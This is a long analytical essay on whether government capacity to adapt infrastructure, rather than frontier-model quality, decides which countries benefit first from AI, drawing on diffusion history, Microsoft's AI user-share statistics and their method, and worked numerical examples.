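# Does government capacity to adapt infrastructure decide which countries benefit first from AI?

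## What the claim says and what it competes with

Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread unevenly between countries, and the countries that use it most are rarely the ones that build the best models. A handful of companies in the United States and China make most frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. People in most countries can use those models, or slightly older ones, over the internet, but countries differ in diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and its public services. One explanation is that a country gains early from AI if its government can reorganise roads, rules and public services around the technology, and that the quality of the country's own models matters less.

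Microsoft, which sells AI products, estimates each country's AI user share, the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (software that produces text, images or code on request) in a given period. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United Arab Emirates came first at 70.1% and Singapore second at 63.4%. The United States came 21st at 31.3%, a little behind Hungary and Taiwan. China, the other country that builds frontier models, was not in the top 25. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) that the American share had risen to 33.0% by the second quarter and the country's rank had not changed.

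The ranking shows differences between countries, but it does not show that governments cause them. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that AI use is 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones, and is higher where many residents are of college age. Geography and age may contribute as much to the low US average as federal action or inaction.

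### The claim, term by term

The claim is that, among countries that can all buy access to good models, those whose governments adapt infrastructure fastest benefit first.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions: to build, license, staff, coordinate and enforce. It is different from the will to act. If a parliament votes to put AI in every school but nobody in the country can get the schools online, the government has the will but lacks the capacity. A very capable government may instead consider AI and choose to go slowly. The two cases look alike from outside because the schools lack AI in both.

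Infrastructure adaptation covers the changes a government makes to physical systems, legal rules or public administration so that people can use AI in them. A city makes a physical adaptation when it fits its traffic lights with transmitters that send the colour of the light to self-driving cars. A legal adaptation might be a privacy rule that specifies when a clinic may run patients' letters through a translation program. A benefits office makes an administrative adaptation when it moves twenty years of paper files into one searchable database and trains its clerks to check the replies an AI system drafts. Many projects need more than one kind, since the database does little good if the law forbids the AI system to read it.

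The claim depends on every country being able to buy access to AI, a condition that failed for about two and a half weeks in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, including Americans, because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

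Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude from the episode, in *Sovereign by necessity*, that the state that hosts a developer can withdraw a frontier model within days, without notice and regardless of alliances. They see a partial hedge in open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run without the developer's help, but these models are less capable. In one test they describe, British and American government institutes had AI models try to break into a simulated company network, which took 32 steps. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2026, reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The June order was short and covered two models from one company. If the producing states rationed access for years, though, the claim would not apply.

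### Four meanings of "benefit"

"Benefit" can mean at least four things here, and a country can lead on one and lag on another.

Use is the simplest measure of benefit and the one with the best figures, but it is also the least informative. Someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months counts the same in Microsoft's user share as someone who works with one all day. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) finds that AI is spreading quickly in developing countries compared with earlier technologies, but that intensity of use and overall effectiveness remain well below the level of rich countries.

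Productivity is how much an economy produces from the labour and capital it puts in. *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) compared AI adoption with productivity growth in 20 high-income economies and found a weak link, with adoption accounting for 31% of the variation. The sample is small, and the growth figures run from 2018 to 2023, mostly before chatbots were in wide use. South Korea still illustrates that a country can have high AI adoption and low productivity growth, and so benefit in one sense of the word but not the other.

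A third meaning of "benefit" is better public services, such as shorter waits or fewer mistakes in a tax office. Here the government itself uses the AI, so its capacity matters almost by definition. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact*, institutions not designed for digital delivery, weak data systems, unreliable power and too little computing capacity hold many governments back. The claim is easiest to defend on this meaning but also least surprising, since a capable government would probably run better services with or without AI.

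The last meaning is national power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that power goes to the countries that spread a technology widely. He makes this argument in GZERO Media's *Winning the AI race isn't about who invented it first*, a conversation produced with Microsoft. Sadegh-Zadeh et al. (2026) also expect states that adopt and govern AI quickly to gain strategic advantages. Frontier models matter more to national power than to the other three meanings. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to them is becoming part of national cyber defence. Administering benefits well does not protect a country from an attacker with a better model.

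### Three rival explanations

The claim combines two separate ideas, that spreading AI matters more than inventing it and that governments set the pace of the spread. The economist Lee Jong-Wha defends the first in *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact* (2026), writing that those who apply AI will determine its economic impact. He prescribes skills, technological capability and the reorganisation of industry, but private firms do much of the work in all three. One could therefore accept Lee's whole article and still doubt that governments decide who benefits first.

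A rival explanation, which rejects the first idea, is that the quality of a country's own frontier models decides which countries benefit first. A country with its own leading developers cannot lose access to them at another state's order, and it keeps the profits. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) builds this view into a model of competition between states by assuming that a country's national power in AI follows from its total computing capability. Because the paper assumes this, it is not evidence for it. It is also uncertain how long a lead in models lasts. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* argues that other states will steal the models, and it quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceding that a state that made theft its top priority would succeed.

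The second rival explanation is that income and the mix of jobs decide which countries benefit first. Today's AI helps most with office work, which is more common in rich countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that such work employs 61% of workers in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. The paper combines figures like these into a measure of national AI exposure, which is how far a country's mix of occupations consists of tasks that current AI could speed up. Exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and countries that score 0.10 higher tend to have an AI user share 19 percentage points higher. Anthropic (2025) found that use of its own models also rises strongly with national income. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest, and India 0.27 times as much. On this account, governments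 look important only because rich countries tend to have capable ones. But this does not easily explain why the United States, which is rich and has many office workers, ranks only 21st.

A third rival credits private firms and workers' skills, since firms have to decide to use AI and their workers have to know how. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) measured how much more likely workers in 35 European countries are to use generative AI when their jobs are well suited to it. This difference varied a great deal between countries and was closely correlated with the share of workers who spend all or almost all of their time at a computer (0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among countries with similar computer use, suitable jobs translated into actual use more often in those with more workplace training.

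The best case that governments matter separately from these three comes from *AI readiness is a policy choice*, published by the World Bank and written by its economist Pierre Mandon. Mandon used a 2023 International Monetary Fund index that scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation, and regulation and ethics. He compared each country's score with the one predicted from the sophistication of its exports and research. Twenty-four countries beat the prediction, including Singapore, Malaysia and Rwanda, while the United States scored about as expected. The overperformers stood out most consistently on regulation and ethics. Ghana and Rwanda, for example, had set up offices for responsible AI and passed privacy laws in line with international standards.

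Mandon interprets the gap between a country's actual and predicted scores as a sign of deliberate policy. That may be partly right, but the gap also reflects anything else the prediction leaves out, such as foreign aid or a common business language. The index also measures regulation, so a government that passes a privacy law raises its score whether or not anyone in the country then uses AI. The study is evidence that poor countries can prepare for AI, but it doesn't measure whether they benefit from it.

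The rival explanations are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Malaysian law requires private operators to pay a levy that funds workforce training. If Malaysian workers then adopt AI quickly, their skills and the state's requirement that employers fund training would both help explain it.

### A worked example

A small invented example shows why uptake could matter more than the quality of a model. Suppose that a country's total gain from AI is the share of its tasks on which people use AI, multiplied by the average gain on each of those tasks:

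total gain = share of tasks × gain per task

Country A has the better model, and country B has the better uptake.

| Case | Share of tasks | Gain per task | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Country B | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Country A, drawing level with B | 33.3% | 30% | 10% |
| Country B, after buying A's model | 50% | 30% | 15% |

B gains more although its model is worse. To match B's gain, A must raise its uptake from a fifth of all tasks to a third. The last row shows the situation the claim describes, where everyone can buy the better model, so A and B differ only in uptake.

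The multiplication is misleading if a better model itself raises uptake. If A had only B's weaker model and uptake stayed at 20%, A's total would fall from 6% to 4%, and the better model would seem to be worth 2 points. But some people would stop using the weaker model. If uptake fell to 15%, the total would be 3%, so the better model would be worth 3 points. Treating the two factors as independent therefore gives too little credit to the model and too much to whoever seems responsible for the uptake.

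AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025. Microsoft links the rise to the release of GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI made and which was much better in Korean than its predecessors. Japan's acceleration in early 2026 also followed improvements in Japanese, but new national policies took effect around the same time, and Microsoft does not separate their effects. These cases count against any version of the claim in which model quality hardly matters. They give much less support to the idea that a country needs its own frontier models, because the model that drew in Korean users was American, and Americans could use it too.

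The calculation also uses the same gain for every task. People probably start with the tasks where AI helps most, so the average gain per task is likely to fall as uptake grows. B's lead would then be smaller than the table shows.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Economic history can supply a mechanism by showing how earlier technologies spread and what slowed them down, but AI may not follow the same path. Statistics across countries can show whether AI use rises with income, job mix or the quality of government, but those three tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them explains the differences in use. Robotaxis, which drive themselves within a defined area, allow a closer comparison because similar vehicles operate under different governments. However, the companies choose their cities and may pick ones where success was already likely.

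Natural experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. They compare places or firms that a policy reached with similar ones it did not reach, usually within a single country, which leaves open how much of the gap between countries the policy explains. Controlled trials assign an AI tool at random and can measure the gain per task precisely, but they reveal little about how fast a government could bring the same tool to a million people. Case studies can trace who did what and in which order, though researchers more often write up projects that worked. Incident reports help fill that gap by recording how deployments failed. They cannot give a failure rate without a count of the trips or decisions that went well. Laws and standards show what a government decided, but not whether it could enforce the decision.

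## Theory and economic history of how technologies spread

Jeffrey Ding made the fullest historical case for diffusion over invention in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He examines why Britain pulled ahead in the first industrial revolution, why the United States overtook it in the second, and why Japan never overtook the United States, as many people in the 1980s expected it to. Ding focuses on how inventions spread, whereas earlier scholars had mostly focused on who made them.

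### Why the gains come late

A general-purpose technology improves over time, and people use it across most sectors once those sectors adapt to it. Economists usually list the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Electric cars don't qualify because they serve only transport. Ding offered a rough test in a podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). Ding said that advances in AI will change how companies make electric cars, but advances in electric cars will do little for AI.

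Factory electrification shows why adaptation takes so long. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners who first switched to electricity replaced the engine with a single electric drive but kept the shafts and belts, and their productivity hardly improved. It rose once they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. For that they needed new layouts, often new buildings, and engineers who could plan both. The economic historian Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. They took about two more decades to reach half, some forty years after the first central power station opened.

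If the gains take that long, a few years' head start in invention is worth little, because other countries can learn of the invention while everyone is still rebuilding factories. Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which he described in his doctoral thesis as the standard explanation (Ding, 2021). According to that theory, a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits from them.

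| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of advantage | Dominating innovation in a few new industries | Spreading one broad technology through most industries |
| When the advantage arrives | Early, while the monopoly lasts | Decades after the invention |
| Where growth appears | Mostly in the new industries | Across the economy |
| Who matters most | Leading scientists and inventors | A large body of ordinary engineers |

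Ding thinks AI is a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving and many industries already use it. He also notes that inventors who cite machine-learning patents work in a wider range of fields than those who cite biotechnology patents. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reviews with a reply from Ding, the political scientist Daniel Drezner objected that the theory is of little use if scholars can recognise such technologies only in hindsight. Ding conceded that nobody can forecast them precisely but cited work that scores a technology by how many classes of patent use its vocabulary. He had already admitted on the podcast that people expected great things of nanotechnology two decades ago. The objection has since lost some of its force for AI, because people already use it for many kinds of work.

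### Three contests between great powers

Ding argues that during the first industrial revolution Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics than France did, but not better inventors, since many of the major breakthroughs were French. Mechanics' institutes held night lectures for working men, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Machinery therefore spread between industries faster in Britain than elsewhere.

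Leading-sector theorists' favourite example is Germany, whose firms dominated the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century. The best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Yet between 1870 and 1913 the United States became the most productive large economy. Ding credits machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that any part would fit any copy of a product, and workers no longer had to file each part to size. The method worked for guns, sewing machines and bicycles, and American colleges trained a wide base of mechanical engineers who could introduce it.

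Japan matters most to the argument because the two theories predict different outcomes there. Its firms led the world in consumer electronics and some semiconductor components, and Japanese productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it. According to the leading-sector theory, Japan should then have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread more widely in the United States, especially in services. American universities could each set their own software courses, while Japan's education ministry tried to direct the curriculum centrally. Wei and Solingen, two of the reviewers, single out this case as strong support for Ding because the expected event did not happen.

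Another reviewer, David Kang, doubts that computers had much to do with Japan's failure to match the American economy. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher output per person to catch up. It also put off reform and grew by only about 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding answered that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together, and that Japan came close on both in the early 1990s, when its total output peaked at 71% of the American figure and its output per person at about 85%. This answers the objection about population better than the one about reform. Delayed reform could have slowed both growth and the spread of computers through Japanese services, and a single case cannot separate the effect of delayed reform from that of slow computer adoption.

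### Skills, and where the state comes in

Ding attributes all three outcomes to skill infrastructure, meaning the education and training that give many people the engineering skills a particular technology needs. Engineers turn scattered know-how into standard methods, which small firms can then follow without hiring exceptional talent. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he said that for AI this meant support for community colleges and skill certificates. He expected the United States to do better than China because it has more institutions that can train ordinary AI engineers and closer ties between universities and firms.

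Ding's account supports the idea that diffusion matters more than invention. It gives much less support to the idea that governments determine which countries benefit first by reorganising roads, rules and public services, since none of those appears in his explanation. A country could train engineers very well and still take years to license a self-driving bus. In Ding's view, a strong central administration may even be a handicap. He suggests that decentralised systems respond better when the demand for skills shifts, counts central direction against Japan, and is sceptical of China's attempt to introduce an AI degree across its universities.

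Victor Seow, a historian of technology, interprets Ding's cases differently. He sees governments designing curricula, coordinating supply chains and restructuring institutions, and he treats the state and its allied institutions as the main agent of diffusion. If he is right, state capacity contributed to diffusion in these cases all along. But Ding grants that he gives no precise recipe for which arrangements work, and Wei and Solingen object that he infers good skill infrastructure from the fact that diffusion happened. Ding says that night lectures in one century and computer science degrees in another served the same function.

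Drezner's harshest criticism is that the book contains no politics. Nobody in it has to choose between groups that would win and lose from a new technology, and the payoff comes so late that no elected government has much reason to work for it. Ding suggested in reply that the benefits of diffusion are spread thinly over many firms, while protecting one glamorous industry benefits a small group that will lobby for it. He also named the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that subsidises chip factories and research, as a long-term investment in skills, provided the government carries them out in full, which depends on state capacity.

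Ding also asks which great power leads after several decades, whereas the claim under examination is about which countries benefit first. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which top Microsoft's table of AI use, are too small for his theory to cover, and the United States, the country he considers best placed, stands 21st. This ranking doesn't contradict his theory, since AI use today differs from productivity in 2050, but his history cannot explain it.

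### China's diffusion deficit

Ding applies the theory to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024). He separates innovation capacity, the ability to produce things new to the world, from diffusion capacity. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) defines diffusion capacity as a state's ability to spread and adopt innovations after they first appear. He argues that most assessments of Chinese science and technology measure innovation capacity, using indicators such as research spending and the standing of the country's best universities.

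To measure the gap, he sorted the indicators of the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries, into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average rank was about 14th on the innovation indicators and about 47th on the diffusion indicators. He has since pointed out that many Chinese companies still did not use cloud computing in 2025, although renting computing power over the internet makes it much easier for a firm to adopt AI. The question for him is whether firms in an inland province like Qinghai, or in a Midwestern state like Iowa, can use what the leading laboratories produce. He called this a "diffusion marathon" in a South China Morning Post interview, excerpted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026).

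The sorting involves judgement, and an average of ranks gives a trivial indicator the same weight as an important one. National averages also describe China poorly, since its coastal cities are richer than its interior. Seow asks what counts as successful uptake of any technology, and by whose metrics. This is a practical problem for Chinese AI. According to The Wire China, a magazine on the Chinese economy, more than 90% of China's population is online, yet the top Chinese models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, which would support Ding. But people can download some of the best Chinese models free and run them on their own machines, and these users are hard to count.

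Other scholars think China has understood diffusion best. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard call its policy "diffusion-forward", and the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* argues that the American view of the competition as a race has obscured what the two countries are competing over. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) takes the opposite view and blames a vicious cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. The Chinese government runs large programmes to get AI into industry, and few people doubt its ability to build things. If Ding or Guo and Xu are right, a state can have plenty of that ability and still spread a technology poorly, perhaps because firms with no customers for extra output have little reason to adopt it.

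### What governments and armies need in order to adopt

Ding says little about administration. *The Autonomous Power of the State*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), separates despotic power, what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone, from infrastructural power, the ability to carry out decisions across the whole territory. An ancient emperor could have any courtier killed but could not tax a farmer's income at source, while a modern democracy has little despotic power and much infrastructural power. Infrastructural power is close to state capacity, and Mann's distinction explains why an authoritarian government is not automatically good at adopting AI, since its orders have no effect if, for example, a local clinic has no one who can follow them.

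Mann also listed the techniques that gave states their reach, among them literacy, coinage, standard weights and faster transport. He noted that traders and churches used these too, and that states often borrowed them. So capable states help technologies spread, but they also become more capable by using technologies that have already spread. A correlation between state capacity and the spread of technology today therefore does not show which came first.

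*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) separates when a technology reaches a country from how intensively people there end up using it. Over two centuries, the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed while the gap in intensity widened, and in the twentieth century intensity contributed most to the divergence in incomes. The World Bank's finding that AI reached developing countries quickly but is thinly used there fits this pattern. Figures on who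 has tried AI may therefore be a poor guide to who will gain from it.

*Cross-Country Technology Adoption* (2004), an earlier study by Comin and Hobijn of more than twenty technologies in 23 industrial economies, found that four things mattered most to how quickly countries adopted a technology: human capital (the education and skills of the population), the type of government, openness to trade, and whether the country had already adopted the technology's predecessors. The finding on human capital is consistent with Ding's argument. The importance of predecessors suggests that a country with poor electricity and internet coverage will start using AI late, and no ministry can fix that coverage in a year. Type of government refers to the political regime, not the administration's competence, so the result supports the state-capacity argument only indirectly.

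Another paper by the same pair, *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), comes closer to Drezner's missing politics. They reasoned that incumbents will lobby against a technology that threatens an existing one, as canal owners had reason to lobby against railways, but will ignore one that replaces nothing. Political institutions that make blocking harder should therefore matter more for technologies that threaten existing ones. They found a large difference of this kind in data on 20 technologies. AI threatens many incumbents, including taxi drivers and translators, so part of what looks like a government's skill in adapting may be its willingness to let some of them lose.

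Armed forces offer another test, since they have a strong motive to adopt what works. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that adoption depends on how much money and reorganisation an innovation requires. The British navy pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build a new way of fighting around it. Most other navies could neither pay for carriers nor manage the reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet the Provisional IRA and other long-established armed groups did not take it up, while younger groups did. Horowitz's explanation is that older organisations find it hard to change their established methods.

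AI looks more like the second example, at least in an office, where a subscription costs little but reorganising work around it is difficult. On Horowitz's reasoning, governments with the longest-established and best-functioning bureaucracies could be slow to adopt AI because they have the most procedures to undo. If so, the quality of existing administration may be a poor measure of a state's capacity to adapt.

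### Institutions as a speed limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI. They distinguish between the invention of new methods and models, the building of products on them, adoption by users, and the slower reorganisation of work around those products. Better models speed up only the early stages. The later ones depend on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, and they think this will take decades, as it did with electricity.

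Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the caution is mostly reasonable.

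Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that rules only slow things down. In a clear example of legal adaptation, the United States passed a law in 2000 that gave electronic signatures the same legal force as ink, and online commerce benefited from the certainty. Still, their argument is that institutions set the pace of AI in general. They do not go on to claim that differences between governments explain differences between countries, and that claim fails if all governments turn out to be about equally slow.

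### The case that frontier models decide

Many officials in Washington came to hold a different theory, that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got there first would keep a lasting dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces these ideas, which caught on there after the release of ChatGPT. If this theory is right, a decades-long contest to spread the technology is irrelevant. The United States accordingly tried to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips.

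The best reason to think AI could spread faster than electricity is that AI can help make the changes needed to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign its factory. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, can work with the software an office already has, read its scanned forms and write the code that links two old databases. Much of the forty-year delay that David described was the time people needed to invent and learn the complementary changes. If AI does a good part of that work, the delay may shrink to a few years.

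This especially weakens the case for skill infrastructure. Ding's mechanism depends on many ordinary engineers because machine tools did not come with the engineering skill needed to use them. A country short of software engineers can now rent much of that skill by the hour if it has access to a good enough AI model. The model then partly replaces the broad training that Ding thought was necessary. Wei and Solingen raise the related possibility that AI replaces workers so fast that its self-replication becomes the main driver of diffusion. Ding himself acknowledged on The New Bazaar that adopting AI may depend less on engineering than on being able to communicate with the system.

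AI also speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports that in October its agents completed without help about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results are uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of the jobs that involved checking on a model's training but failed on 75% of the difficult coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The leading companies also keep stronger models in-house than those they sell. They can therefore use their best model to build the next one before any foreign customer can use either, and their lead may grow.

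How much would such a lead matter to a country that is good at uptake? The invented countries from the first section give a rough answer. Country B used AI on 50% of its tasks and country A on 20%, so B stays ahead until A's gain per task is 2.5 times as large as B's. Suppose that B loses access to new models and has to use ones that are n years old, while the gain per task from the newest models grows by a fixed rate g each year. A catches up when

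(1 + g)ⁿ = 2.5

If the gain grows by 10% a year, B can be more than nine years behind before A passes it. At 50% a year, the limit is a little over two years, and if the gain doubles every year, it is about sixteen months. Much of the disagreement between Ding and the officials in Washington therefore depends on how fast the models improve at useful work and how long one state can deny them to another. This calculation leaves out that people in B would use a worse model less, which shortens all three periods.

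Access is less secure than it was when Ding wrote his book. The American order of June 2026 lasted far less than sixteen months, but several of the best open-weight models, the usual hedge against losing access, are Chinese. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models, although company leaders at the conference described no pressure to close theirs. In October the Chinese commerce ministry proposed controls that would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that technology already released as open source would be exempt. As long as that exemption holds, it is hard to see how anyone could keep a determined country sixteen months behind.

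In 2024, Ding expected the commercial use of AI to be messier than the theory of runaway self-improvement suggests, because people would still have to monitor the systems and reorganise their work around them. Evidence from OpenAI's own staff partly supports this. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few of them were comfortable running many agents, while most used agents sparingly and hesitantly. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities. If uptake is uneven inside the company that makes the agents, we should expect it to be more uneven in a tax office.

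However, success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. AI research is a nearly ideal setting for agents because the work happens on computers, the results are easy to check, and nobody needs a licence to try something. OpenAI's figures are therefore good evidence that models will keep improving quickly, but weak evidence about how fast a hospital or a city can absorb them.

### Which analogies hold up

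The rebuilt factory remains a good analogy where the obstacle is a law, a question of liability or a way of running an office that nobody has the authority to change. An AI agent can draft a new privacy statute in a minute, but a parliament still has to pass it. The analogy is weaker for physical infrastructure. Engineers could not make a motor that made up for a badly laid-out factory, but some companies have made robotaxis that can drive on ordinary roads in some cities.

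The analogy with ordinary engineers partly holds. Countries need fewer people who can write routine code, but probably more who can tell whether an AI agent's output is right and have the authority to act on that judgment. Nobody has good measurements of how many such people a country has, and Ding's evidence on degrees and curricula does not measure this.

The German chemical industry is the most instructive comparison because its American customers lost access to it. American textile mills bought most of their dyes from Germany until the First World War, when the British blockade cut off the supply. The US government later seized German-owned patents and licensed them to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena compared chemical fields in which the government granted such licences with fields in which it did not, and found that American invention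 rose by about 20% in the licensed fields. With many trained chemists and a government able to seize and license patents at scale, the United States was able to make up for the loss. A government that lost access to a frontier AI model could not regain it through licensing, because a patent publicly describes an invention, whereas the model stays on its maker's servers.

Ding's case studies cover only three contests between great powers, and coin tosses would pick all three winners one time in eight. He strengthens the evidence by tracing how the technology spread in each country and adding a statistical chapter on software training and computer use in a larger group of countries. Yet he chose the cases knowing how they ended, and the rivals differed in size, trade and politics as well as skills. Comin's data cover far more countries and avoid hand-picked cases, but they do not isolate the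 effect of government action. Both make it likely that using an invention widely and intensively matters more than inventing it first when it is available to all, but neither shows how much of that use a government can bring about.

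## Cross-country statistics on who uses AI

Statistics on AI itself are another way to test what governments contribute, because they cover many countries at the same time. Most of the comparisons use Microsoft's AI user share, so how the company calculates it matters.

### How Microsoft counts AI users

Microsoft cannot observe everyone who opens a chatbot. It can observe some of what people do on computers that run Windows, its operating system, and it extrapolates from there to whole populations. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) puts the number of Windows devices behind the estimate at more than a billion. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method, which multiplies three quantities:

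user share = share of Windows users who use AI × computers per person × phone factor

For the first quantity, the team counts the Windows users who visit any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, excluding anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. Windows users can refuse to send Microsoft their data, and in parts of Europe the great majority do. If a country's proportion of users who share data is below the world average, the team combines the country's own figure with the world figure. The lower the proportion, the more weight the world figure gets.

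Suppose that half of all Windows users worldwide share data, and 20% of those who share it use AI. In one country, only a fifth share data, and 45% of those use AI. The country's own figure then gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%, a third below the observed figure. This adjustment is sensible if the few who share data are unusual, but it also makes a country where many people use AI and few share data look closer to average than it is.

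For the second quantity, Misra and colleagues estimate how many computers and tablets a country has per person of working age, then rescale the result so that the least equipped country scores 0.1 and a country near the top scores 1. A score of 1 treats everyone as having a computer, whether or not they do. The estimate also counts devices, not the people who have them, so a banker with two laptops and a builder with none count the same as two people with one laptop each.

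Phones are the weakest part of the estimate. The team has little direct data on phones, so it assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as the rest of their web use. It then has to avoid counting people twice. If D is the share of people who use AI on a computer and M the share who use it on a phone, the final figure is

user share = D + M − D × M

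This formula is right only if using AI on a computer makes a person no more likely to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the two probably go together and expect a slight overestimate, but it could be larger. If AI use were equally common on phones and computers, a reported user share of 73% would correspond to 48% of people using AI on each. If these were all the same people, the true share would be 48%. The same correction would reduce a reported 33% to 18%. The two countries stay in the same order, so their ranking is more reliable than the percentages, as long as the balance between phones and computers is similar in both.

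Misra and colleagues warn that their data on China, Russia and Iran are incomplete. Their list of services includes several Chinese chatbots but leaves out ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular in China. China's 15.4% in their table for the first half of 2025 is therefore probably too low.

### The latest ranking

Microsoft released its AI adoption estimates for the second quarter of 2026, covering 147 economies, on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranked first at 73.3%, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026), which lists the top ten, and the Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). IT之家 gives 70.1% for the UAE, but that is the first-quarter figure.

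| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Latest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 1 |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 2 |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% | 3 |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 4 |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% | 5 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 12 |
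| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 21 |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% | |

The order at the top has hardly changed in a year. Apart from South Korea, most countries have moved a place or two.

Microsoft describes a widening gap in AI use between the Global North, roughly the rich industrial countries, and the Global South. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But AI use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the North's rate barely changed relative to the South's, going from 1.75 to 1.78 times as high.

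Anthropic's data on its Claude models offer a partial check on Microsoft's ranking. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population, so 1 means average use. Israel led with 7, followed by Singapore (4.57), Australia (4.10), New Zealand (4.05) and South Korea (3.73). Singapore is second on both lists, so its position is unlikely to be just a quirk of Microsoft's method. But the UAE is not in Claude's top five, and Israel was only 12th in Microsoft's table at the time.

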